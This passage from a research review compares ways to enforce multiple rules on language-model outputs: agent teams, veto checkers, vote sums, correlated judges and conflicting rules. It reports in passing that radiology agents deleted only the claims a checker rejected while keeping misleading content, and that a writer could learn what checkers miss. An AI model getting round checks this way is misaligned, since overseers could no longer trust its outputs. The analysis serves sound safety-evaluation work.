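A single judge can also be too lenient. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models answered prompts with ten instructions. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as meeting all ten, while a program found that only 21.3% did. A developer who relied on such a judge for safety rules that no program can check would have no easy way to notice the error.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

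Teams of agents usually read and write much more text than a single agent. If a team gets better results, the extra computation may be the reason, and a single agent given the same amount might do as well. The comparisons below are meant to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of dividing the work. All of them divide the work by task or role rather than giving each agent its own rule.

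In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models on questions that require several facts in a chain. The models worked either alone or in one of five kinds of team, and a whole team had the same limit as a single model on thinking tokens, which are used for intermediate reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for several workers. In the debate team, members criticised each other's answers. In another, members had roles such as fact finder and sceptic, and the ensemble chose among independent answers.

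| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Separate roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The figures are average accuracies over the four models and two sets of questions. Most teams beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the best average, although debate sometimes beat it with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ensemble improved by 14 points between the smallest and largest token allowances, but this only brought it level with the single agent.

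Even with the same limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone, yet the team did worse. Out of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

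Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer, so an agent that sees only the summary has no better basis for its decision than one that sees the whole text. In Scofield's model, each agent sees the whole request and the whole draft, so dividing the work need not lose any information. It doesn't create any either.

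The theorem describes the best possible use of the information, and real models can fall short of that. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text a model received. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single agent did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team did clearly better. The single agent also did better than the team when they added harmless but irrelevant sentences.

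A model that overlooks one rule in a long list is also failing to use information it was given, so dividing the work might help with long lists of rules too. This is a guess, because Tran and Kiela exclude safety constraints from their study.

### When a team is supposed to help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, offers a rule of thumb for choosing between a single agent and a team. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, call it the most comprehensive study so far, with 260 configurations of nine models, five designs and six sets of tasks. According to their summary, using a team improved results where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and worsened them where it succeeded more often.

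The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Leaving out the other factors, the effect of adding agents was proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. Kim and colleagues present this as a practical guide and not as a law, and the second number was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for related results.

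They matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial. But a team with a central manager took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so the team probably read far more text. Taken at face value, the rule of thumb would favour a team for the eight-rule prompts, since almost none of Vasileva's models would come near 45% on them.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in simulated customer service, which is much closer to the shop's situation. Another language model played customers of an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The agent had to follow a written policy, and it succeeded if the database or the customer's phone ended in the right state. In the team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a database agent made all lookups and changes, and a policy adviser answered questions about the rules. All three ran on the same model as the single agent.

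To set the team's token limit, Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without one and found the number of tokens that three quarters of its conversations stayed within. They let the team write up to four times that many. They tested six models in about 7,950 conversations. Across the 12 combinations of model and business in their main analysis, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points below the single agent's (95% confidence interval, 12 to 44 points). No combination showed a benefit from the team with the standard simulated customer. When another model played the customer, the team's success rate was 10 points higher than the single agent's in one case.

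Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the drop in success. So Yang and Shi repeated three cases without a token limit, all of which had a single-agent success rate near or below 45%. They also built a stronger single agent that planned and reviewed each action within one conversation, under the same token limit as the team.

| Case | One agent | One agent with planning and review | Team | Team without limit |
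|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| Phone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

In the Gemini case, removing the limit nearly tripled the team's success rate. The team then matched the ordinary single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The single agent with planning and review used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary one and did not reliably do better. The team's extra computation therefore went to coordination and did not improve service.

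Yang and Shi report that the team had a serious flaw. The coordinator planned changes to the database without seeing what the database tools could do, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the coordinator's orders exactly as written. Showing the coordinator the tool descriptions raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. Their results are strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

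They also warn against a statistical trap in judging when teams help. Suppose the single agent happens to have a bad run. Its measured score is then too low, and the team's apparent gain is too high by the same amount. If a fraction *λ* of the variation in single-agent scores is real and the rest is chance, and if the true gain changes by *β* for each point of ability, the fitted slope tends towards

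*λβ* − (1 − *λ*).

With *λ* = 0.9 and no true relationship, the slope would still be −0.1, and teams would seem to help weak agents most. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring a model's ability on the other two businesses. The resulting slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so it is unclear whether ability matters.

Whether the team broke fewer rules matters as much to the shop. In the main comparison, which had 1,950 conversations per design, the single agent failed by making a change it should not have made in 55 conversations and the team in 43, a difference that chance could easily explain. Failures to make a required change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team, excluding conversations that ran out of tokens. In the airline conversations that ended successfully, a judge model found forbidden offers or statements in 6.5% of the single agent's conversations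 and 5.1% of the team's.

The policy adviser had little chance to prevent violations because it answered only when the coordinator asked, and the coordinator could ignore the answer. With some models, the coordinator asked in fewer than one conversation in ten. Yang and Shi also designed a version in which the adviser could veto a message or a database change, but they did not evaluate it.

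## One checker per rule, with power to block

A checker with a veto cannot be ignored, unlike the policy adviser in Yang and Shi's team. Each checker judges the draft e-mail under a single rule. If any checker objects, the system blocks the e-mail or returns it to the writing model with the reason, so the model can try again.

Let *v*ⱼ be 1 if checker *j* approves the draft and 0 if it objects. With *k* checkers, the veto releases the draft only if

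*v*₁ · *v*₂ · … · *v*ₖ = 1.

The veto multiplies the checkers' judgments of whether a draft satisfies each rule, whereas the joint satisfaction rate uses the same kind of product for whether the draft actually does. If the checkers were always right, the veto would release exactly the drafts in the joint acceptable set. This would hold without convexity, distances or well-chosen weights, and for drafts from any source, including a penalty-weighted model. In practice, the result depends on how often the checkers are wrong.

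### Vetoes, majorities and sums

A majority vote releases a draft if more than half the checkers approve it. Majority voting makes sense when all the checkers answer the same question. But when each checks a different rule, an e-mail that breaks only one of the shop's three rules still goes out, by two votes to one. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports the same problem among parties voting on changes to a rule they share. Under a two-of-three majority, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect.

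Multi-Agent Verification, which Lifshitz and colleagues published in February 2025, has many verifiers but no veto. A candidate's score is the share of verifiers that approve it:

(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₖ)/*k* = 1 − [(1 − *v*₁) + … + (1 − *v*ₖ)]/*k*.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of penalties, in which each objection adds a penalty of 1/*k* and approvals from other verifiers can offset it. Suppose two of ten verifiers wrongly object to a clean e-mail, and one rightly objects to an e-mail containing the phone number. The e-mail with the phone number wins by nine approvals to eight. If each verifier had a veto, neither e-mail would be sent.

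Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 verifiers from two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, by varying what each one checked and how. For each subject, they kept the subset that worked best on practice questions. The writing model produced 16 answers per question. The table compares the answer that the most verifiers approved with a single answer, the most common of the 16, and the one that a trained scoring model rated highest.

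| Writing model and test | Single answer | Most approvals | Most common answer | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, competition mathematics | 64.7% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, competition mathematics | 68.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, graduate science | 45.0% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, graduate science | 54.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, programming | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |

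Adding up approvals usually beat a single answer, even though the verifiers were weaker than the writers. It beat the other two methods less consistently.

One of their examples shows why a sum suits these tests. Five verifiers judged a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. One, assigned to unit conversions, approved it because the problem had no units to convert, and another approved it without working through the steps. The other three found the mistake and rightly outvoted them. But with one checker per safety rule, the checker that objects may be the only one that looked for the violation.

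Better weights do not solve this problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined 33 verifiers whose quality varied widely and found that weighting them raised success by up to 11.2 percentage points over counting them equally. But weights only change how many approvals it takes to outvote an objection. To give every verifier a veto, the designer has to require the maximum total score.

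Some systems mix these methods. *AgentV-RL* (2026) averages two verifiers' scores when choosing among finished solutions, but sends a solution back for revision if either verifier finds an error. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives selected evaluators a veto and also requires a quorum of approvals. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes checkers for changes to a wireless network, one of which vetoes any change that would deprive part of the network of its guaranteed minimum resources. Any veto rejects the change, unanimous approval releases it, and in all other cases the change goes to a human.

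When every checker can block, an output must pass all of them, so their vetoes cannot express a rule that offers alternatives. Suppose a refund e-mail must include either the customer's account number or a link to the page that shows it. If one checker required the number and another required the link, they would block every e-mail that contained only one. *Think Before You Act* (2026) deals with a similar policy, which allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds. Its reviewer answers a separate yes/no question about each condition, and a logical formula with "and" and "or" combines the answers.

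### How small errors add up

Suppose the shop has ten rules, each with its own checker, and each checker independently makes the mistake of objecting to 2% of the drafts that satisfy its rule. A draft that satisfies all ten rules then gets through with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the checkers block about 18% of fully compliant drafts.

Now suppose that the writer breaks each rule 10% of the time and each checker misses 5% of violations. For a single rule, a draft gets past the checker if it complies and the checker approves, or if it breaks the rule and the checker misses it:

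0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887.

With ten rules, 0.887¹⁰ of the drafts pass, which is about 30%. The share that pass and also comply with everything is (0.9 × 0.98)¹⁰, or 28.5%. Per thousand drafts, this gives roughly:

| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies every rule | 285 | 64 | 349 |
| Breaks at least one rule | 17 | 634 | 651 |

Without checkers, 65% of the shop's e-mails would break some rule, compared with 5.5% of the e-mails released when each checker can block a draft. A majority vote among the same checkers would release more than 99% of the drafts, and about 65% of those would break a rule.

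A sum does better than a majority if the writer produces several candidates. With five candidates, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets all ten approvals, and then the sum, like the veto, selects one that no checker objected to. In the other 17% of cases, the sum sends an e-mail despite an objection. An e-mail with exactly nine approvals breaks some rule about 85% of the time, because most objections are correct when violations are this common.

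All these figures assume that the writer breaks each rule independently of the others, that the checkers err independently, and that violations of other rules do not affect a checker's verdict. Vasileva's results suggest that the writer's violations cluster, in which case more than 35% of drafts would be fully compliant. Wrong objections may cluster too. If all ten checkers wrongly objected to the same drafts, they would block only 2% of compliant drafts instead of 18%.

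The chance of missing a violation, by contrast, stays at 5% whether the shop has three checkers or three hundred. If an e-mail breaks only the privacy rule, only the privacy checker can stop it. The medical and refund checkers read the same e-mail, but they do not check for phone numbers. Having one checker per rule covers more rules, but it provides no redundancy unless the rules overlap.

A miss rate of 5% may also be far too optimistic. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on school pupils' faulty programs. Most of the models approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If the shop's checkers missed 75% of violations, 64% of drafts would pass, and 56% of those would break a rule, which is hardly better than with no checkers.

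All 14 of those judges answered the same question, so lowering the number of objections needed to reject an output could help. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues chose this threshold using answers people had already labelled, and a shop would also need labelled examples to choose its own.

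Returning drafts to the writer takes time. At a pass rate of 30%, the writer needs 3.3 drafts on average, or 33 individual checks for one e-mail. If each draft were independent of the others, 5.5% of the released e-mails would still break a rule. But a writer that learns from objections could also learn what a checker fails to notice. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, one party made nine proposals, watched how another voted, and worked out that the other's private limit was about 37; it was actually 38.

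### A second opinion on the same rule

The shop could assign two checkers to the privacy rule and let either one block a draft. If their errors were independent, both would miss a violation only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses this multiplication, under the same condition, for software that identifies members of the public in recordings of council meetings. But adding checkers also increases wrong objections. With two independent checkers on each of ten rules, the shop would block 33% of fully compliant drafts.

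Recent measurements show that language models' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two privacy checkers' misses had that correlation, both would miss

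0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9%

of violations. The second checker would not even halve the misses, whereas an independent one would reduce them twentyfold.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number was about 3.5 for ten judgements from five small open models (*ρ* = 0.21) and 1.4 for the three leading models. The effective number measures independent evidence and does not predict a panel's accuracy. The leading models did worse on pairs of replies from a data set built for safety training. They were right only 71% of the time on average, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

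Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from one company, so using different suppliers did not make them independent. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right about two thirds of the time, so if they could veto drafts, they would also block many good ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items,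 and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Requiring unanimity still helps, but less than it would if the checkers' errors were independent. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs that experts had already marked.

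| Rule for passing a proof | Passed proofs that experts also passed | Good proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges approve | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three approve | 85.5% | 77.7% |

If the three judges had made errors independently, they would all have passed the same bad proof about 0.5% of the time, based on the error rates Grayzel reports for each model. They actually did so about 7% of the time. One in seven of the proofs they approved unanimously was bad.

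Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested still larger committees. They formed every possible committee of up to six models to review database queries and required unanimous approval. Because each added model brought another chance of a veto, committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. The choice of models mattered at every committee size.

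In the same study, CodeLlama 34B, one of the weaker models, judged its own queries no better than chance, while the strongest models judged theirs well. A checker built on the writer's model is most likely to miss the violations that the writer did not recognise, and measuring its miss rate on other models' texts would not show this.

### Rules for programs and rules for models

A program used as a checker may not share a language model's blind spots, and it is fast. *NOMOS* (2026) turned an airline's customer-service policy into ten program rules and compared them with a language model that read the conversation before each change to the database. The language model ran 347 times in 250 simulated conversations and made them take 74% longer, while the program needed about three millionths of a second per decision. The slower checker brought no clear benefit, since the agent completed 47.2%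 of its tasks with the language model and 47.6% with the program.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) went much further and turned 823 mandatory rules from software projects into programs, one per rule. Each program first determines whether its rule applies, and the study does not count inapplicable rules as followed. A checker with veto power also needs this first step, or a refund checker might block an e-mail that has nothing to do with refunds.

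But *VReAct* (2026) points out that a program's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, because the program passes any fault its test does not cover. For example, a program that searches for phone numbers written in digits would miss "five five five, one two three four".

So someone must decide which rules to give to programs. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) breaks rules into single conditions and tests whether language models can make that decision. For example, if a firm must disclose every material conflict of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

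Four models sorted 832 conditions into those a program can settle and those that need judgement. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but much less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, where agreement scored between 0.20 and 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When all four said a program could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time. That accuracy fell to 83% on 73 conditions for a working credit agent, where labelling every condition as suitable for a program would have been right 67% of the time.

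The models made the same mistake on the credit agent's rules because these rules look mechanical. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would only confirm what the agent recorded.

Rhodes therefore had a model write the program and then tested it. The program had to use only information that the agent cannot change, respond when that information changed, and give the same verdict when the record was reworded. This method assigned 20 of the 73 conditions to programs, three of them wrongly. Unanimous agreement assigned 41 to programs, seven of them wrongly. The new method made fewer mistakes mainly because it assigned fewer conditions, since its accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for unanimous agreement. The numbers are small, and a language model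 supplied the reference answers for the legal texts.

### Checkers at work in radiology and banking

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested checkers with the power to block on a task where errors could harm patients. Six language-model agents read simulated patient files and wrote summaries, drafts for cancer conferences and updates on follow-up examinations. Nearly half the cases included a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

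Each agent worked under three levels of protection. The basic level controlled only permissions and formats. The next added 11 fixed rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The highest added a language model that looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions. This model judged several requirements at once, so only the fixed rules come close to one checker per rule. An agent could revise a blocked entry twice.

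| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | none made |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 |
| Permissions, fixed rules and language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 |

Together, the two kinds of checks removed about a third of the serious errors. The fixed rules alone may have had no effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.5. The language model's additional reduction of 3.5 points is better supported, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3.

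About two thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. Even accurate checkers produce many unnecessary blocks when violations are rare. If the shop's writer broke each rule 1% of the time, and the ten checkers had the same error rates as before, 64% of the blocked drafts would be fully compliant. The radiology checkers were probably less accurate than that. In a trial before the study, the language model approved only 16 or 17 of 20 correct sequences of actions. One fixed rule rejected any status claim for which nobody had defined a check, and it caused half of the unnecessary blocks at the middle level. The blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because agents could revise and resubmit. In a hospital, each block would require another revision or take up a person's time.

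In 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, a serious error still remained at the end. Some agents deleted only the claim that the checker had rejected and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. Agents opened the misleading document equally often whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so they had mostly misjudged the information rather than overlooked it. The fixed rules could confirm where a statement came from but not whether it was true. Eminovic and colleagues tried a larger language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker for two agents, but it did not reduce errors further.

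*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a system that checks each rule separately. A language model extracted 36 rules from an Austrian bank's lending policy, then judged 11 real applications against each rule in a separate call, for a total of 396 checks. Voboril did not test whether separate calls work better, a question that OpenAI's test of one model under several policies had also left open.

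The system found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and some that reviewers had overlooked. It missed one because it could not tell whether the loan conditions at the end of an application belonged to the new loan or an old one. It detected the other but reported compliance because the application already mentioned the exception. Related rules sometimes led to the same finding, so their overlap provided some of the redundancy that separate rules lack.

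The bank's reviewers receive these verdicts as advice. Of the 396 checks, 106 gave a verdict other than "compliant", nearly ten per application, so if each of these could block an application, the bank would approve almost nothing. Some of these verdicts were correct, but others were false alarms or concerned information in documents the system could not see. Voboril considers false alarms preferable to missed violations, which is reasonable when a person reviews the verdicts.

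### Filtering first, then optimising

A veto does not rank the drafts that pass. A system can add a second stage that chooses the most useful of them, with penalties for lesser faults such as length or a cold tone. A draft that a checker has rejected cannot be chosen, however useful it is.

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, tested such a hybrid in a simulated network of 80 agents. A language model proposed messages to make the agents cooperate more. In each round, a filter checked six candidate messages and rejected any that used fear, exaggerated or misled, or exceeded a limit on intensity. The system then chose the remaining message that best balanced expected cooperation against penalties for manipulation and pressure. The researchers compared this with a version that used the filter and then picked the most intense remaining message, and with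 a version that had no restrictions.

| Version | Cooperation | Autonomy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Filter only | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.733 |
| Filter, then penalties | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.741 |

The overall score multiplies cooperation, autonomy, information integrity and fairness, so one low value reduces it more than it would reduce an average. The filter accounts for most of the improvement. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that hard limits alone are insufficient, but the two filtered versions differ by only 0.008, while each version's score varied by more than 0.04 over the final steps. The full version also weakened the chosen message by 30% and made its effect fade faster. The simulation calculates autonomy directly from the agents' exposure to messages, so weaker messages automatically raise autonomy.

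Choosing the most useful survivor also carries a risk, because it can favour the violations that the checkers missed. In the ten-rule example, 5.5% of released drafts break a rule. Suppose three drafts pass and the system sends the one that customers would like best. If a draft with a missed violation is always the most pleasing, like the false promise of 45 days, the chance of sending one rises to

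1 − 0.945³ ≈ 16%.

The shop can limit this by checking the winning draft again with a slower, more accurate method, such as having a person or program compare the promised period with the shop's records. Only one draft per customer needs that check.

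## When no output satisfies every rule

When no draft can satisfy every rule, a veto blocks everything, while repair agents and penalty-weighted models still produce text, and details of their design determine which rules it breaks. Scofield's one worked example happens to be such a case. It has three rules for a point (*x*₁, *x*₂):

- rule 1: *x*₁ = 1;
- rule 2: *x*₂ = 1;
- rule 3: *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1.

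In the shop example, let *x*₁ be the length of the return terms and *x*₂ the length of a safety notice about the monitor, both in hundreds of words. The rules require 100 words of return terms, a 100-word notice and a total e-mail length of 100 words. The e-mail can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

### Repair agents that go in circles

Three exact repair agents never finish this e-mail. Agent 3 cuts both parts to 50 words, which gives (½, ½). Agent 1 restores the return terms, giving (1, ½), and agent 2 restores the notice, giving (1, 1). Then agent 3 cuts both parts again. The team soon enters this cycle whatever the first draft looks like.

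If the shop stops the team after a complete round, the order of the turns determines what the customer gets. In the order 1, 2, 3, the round ends at (½, ½), which satisfies only rule 3. In the order 2, 3, 1, it ends at (1, ½), which satisfies only rule 1. In the order 3, 1, 2, it ends at (1, 1), which breaks only rule 3.

Scofield's own agents are softer. Each balances its penalty, half the squared violation, against the size of its edit. According to the paper, repeated rounds take the draft to (⅔, ⅔), the point where the sum of the penalties is smallest. That would be right if the agents' steps shrank towards zero at a suitable rate, as the paper's own convergence theorem requires, but the example keeps the step size fixed at some value *λ*. Let *a* be the value of both coordinates at the end of a round. Agents 1 and 2 raise it to *b* = (*a* + *λ*)/(1 + *λ*), and agent 3 lowers it to (*b*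 + *λ*)/(1 + 2*λ*). The rounds settle where that result equals *a* again, which happens at

*a* = (2 + *λ*)/(3 + 2*λ*).

With *λ* = 1, each part of the e-mail ends up with 60 words. The result is close to the exact agents' 50 words when the steps are very large, and close to 67 only when they are very small.

Elsewhere the paper states that a team cannot converge to a stable solution if no output is acceptable to every agent. The example contradicts this, because every round eventually ends on the same draft even though no draft satisfies all the agents.

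### What a sum of penalties gives up

A single model that minimises the sum of the same three penalties reaches (⅔, ⅔) directly. It writes 67 words of return terms and a 67-word notice, 133 words in all, and misses every rule by a third. Scofield criticises averaging the agents' individual solutions because the result does not satisfy all the rules at once, but (⅔, ⅔), which the paper presents as the team's achievement, does not satisfy them all either.

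The weights decide how the model distributes the violation. With a weight of *w* on each of the first two rules and *v* on the third, both coordinates equal

(*w* + *v*)/(*w* + 2*v*).

The draft then misses rules 1 and 2 by *v*/(*w* + 2*v*) each and rule 3 by *w*/(*w* + 2*v*). Raising *w* makes the two parts longer and puts the e-mail further over length, but no positive weights make the draft satisfy any of the three rules exactly.

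If the penalties are linear, however, and the three weights differ even slightly, the draft with the lowest total penalty satisfies the two rules with the larger weights and completely breaks the third. If rule 2 has the smallest weight, the e-mail has 100 words of return terms and no safety notice.

| Method | Return terms | Safety notice | Total words | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repairs, order 1, 2, 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 3 |
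| Exact repairs, order 2, 3, 1 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 1 |
| Exact repairs, order 3, 1, 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 and 2 |
| Squared penalties, equal weights | 67 | 67 | 133 | none |
| Squared penalties, nine times the weight on rules 1 and 2 | 91 | 91 | 182 | none |
| Linear penalties, smallest weight on rule 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 and 3 |

Spreading the violation across several rules is sensible for length limits, since a notice that is a third too short may still warn the customer. It is a bad idea for rules like the privacy rule, because revealing even half a phone number is a breach. With such rules, a designer would rather deliberately break one than break three slightly.

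Scofield nevertheless concludes that the single model misses the point the team finds, but it does so only because its sum includes the extra term *μ*‖*x*‖². This term makes the model end at 2/(3 + 2*μ) in each coordinate (the paper mistakenly gives 2/(3 + *μ*)). If the term is removed, the model reaches (⅔, ⅔) exactly, while the team, with its fixed step, does not.

### Cycles that minimise nothing in general

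When two exact repair agents have incompatible rules and at least one of their acceptable sets is bounded, they end up passing the draft back and forth between the two closest points, one in each set. The shop could use the distance between these points to measure how badly the rules conflict.

Mathematicians had wondered since the 1960s whether cycles of three or more projections also minimise some function. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no single function has the cycles as its minimisers for every choice of convex sets. Any such function would have to rank a pair of drafts below that same pair, which is impossible.

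Suppose three agents edit a draft in order, where each draft is a point on a map, and some score is always lowest at their cycle. Agent 1 accepts only the origin, and agent 3 accepts only E1, the point one mile east. Agent 2 therefore always receives the draft at the origin and moves it to the nearest point it accepts. If the score is to be lowest at the cycle for any set of points agent 2 might accept, points at the same distance from the origin must have the same score. Two miles east (E2) and two miles west (W2) must therefore score the same. (This can fail at a few exceptional distances, which the proof avoids.) The same holds if agent 3 instead accepts only W1, the point one mile west.

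Now let agent 3 accept the whole road from W1 to E1, and agent 2 only E2. Agent 3 receives the draft at E2 and moves it to E1, so the pair (E2, E1) must score lower than (E2, W1). By the mirror image of this argument, (W2, W1) must score lower than (W2, E1). Together these give

(E2, E1) < (E2, W1) = (W2, W1) < (W2, E1) = (E2, E1),

which is impossible.

A particular team may still happen to minimise something, but for the three length rules, the cycle does not minimise the total amount of editing. Going once around the cycle (½, ½), (1, ½), (1, 1) covers a distance of 1.71. If agents 1 and 2 both chose (1, 1) and agent 3 chose (½, ½), each would have a draft it accepts, and the round trip would be only 1.41.

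Baillon and colleagues also describe a remedy in which each agent proposes a repair to the same draft and the system continues from the average of the proposals. If at least one set is bounded, the drafts converge to a point that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the sets. For the length rules, that point is (¾, ¾). It differs from (⅔, ⅔) because the distance to rule 3's line is the excess length divided by √2, so squaring it halves that rule's weight. A team that averages its proposals therefore does the same as one penalty-weighted model, and it also breaks all three rules. A program can average word counts, but it is unclear what the average of three e-mails would be.

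### When doing nothing is acceptable

A designer can prevent these conflicts by making sure that some output, such as a refusal, satisfies every rule. For example, a refusal always satisfies Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it wants Claude's ethics to work within these limits because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. Prohibitions suit that purpose because even a model with poor judgement can always obey all of them, so it never has to rank one hard constraint above another.

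A useful way to tell whether a rule is a prohibition is to check whether an empty reply would satisfy it. "Never leave a customer's question unanswered" is worded as a prohibition but fails this test, because an empty reply breaks it. An empty e-mail misses each of the three length rules by 100 words, but it would satisfy all three if the shop turned them into upper limits.

Inaction can also stop being acceptable partway through a task. An agent harms nobody by doing nothing before it touches the customer's account, but if it stops after charging her for a replacement monitor, she is left without the money or the monitor. A rule against charging for undelivered goods therefore starts as a prohibition and becomes a duty to act once the agent takes the payment.

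Where the rules include duties, the shop can deliberately create a safe output. It could reword the refund rule so that an e-mail must either state the terms correctly or say that a member of staff will reply. A standard hand-over message would then satisfy all three of the shop's original rules, and checkers with a veto would always have something to release. But the system could then hand over every case without breaking a rule, so its task objective has to reward real answers.

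### What models drop when nobody tells them

Besides solvable prompts, Vasileva gave the 15 models 444 prompts whose rules provably contradict one another. One prompt bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". As expected, no answer satisfied all the rules, so the useful result is which rules the models kept.

| Rules in conflict | First rule kept | Second rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Include given words / avoid a letter they contain | 73–100% | 0–7% |
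| Use no digits / include certain numbers or equations | 84–91% | 0–4% |
| Put animals with an "r" in their names in order / avoid "r" | 33% | 7% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before / use no word twice | 62% | 2% |

Vasileva reads general principles into these results, including that concrete requirements beat abstract prohibitions and that prohibitions beat requirements. These two are hard to reconcile. A required word overrode the ban on a letter, but the ban on digits overrode required numbers. A shop can't use either principle to predict whether its privacy rule would hold if it conflicted with a duty to quote an account number.

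The preferences were stable. When Vasileva placed the clash between required words and a banned letter among two to six other rules, the models still included the required words in 82% to 89% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 4%.

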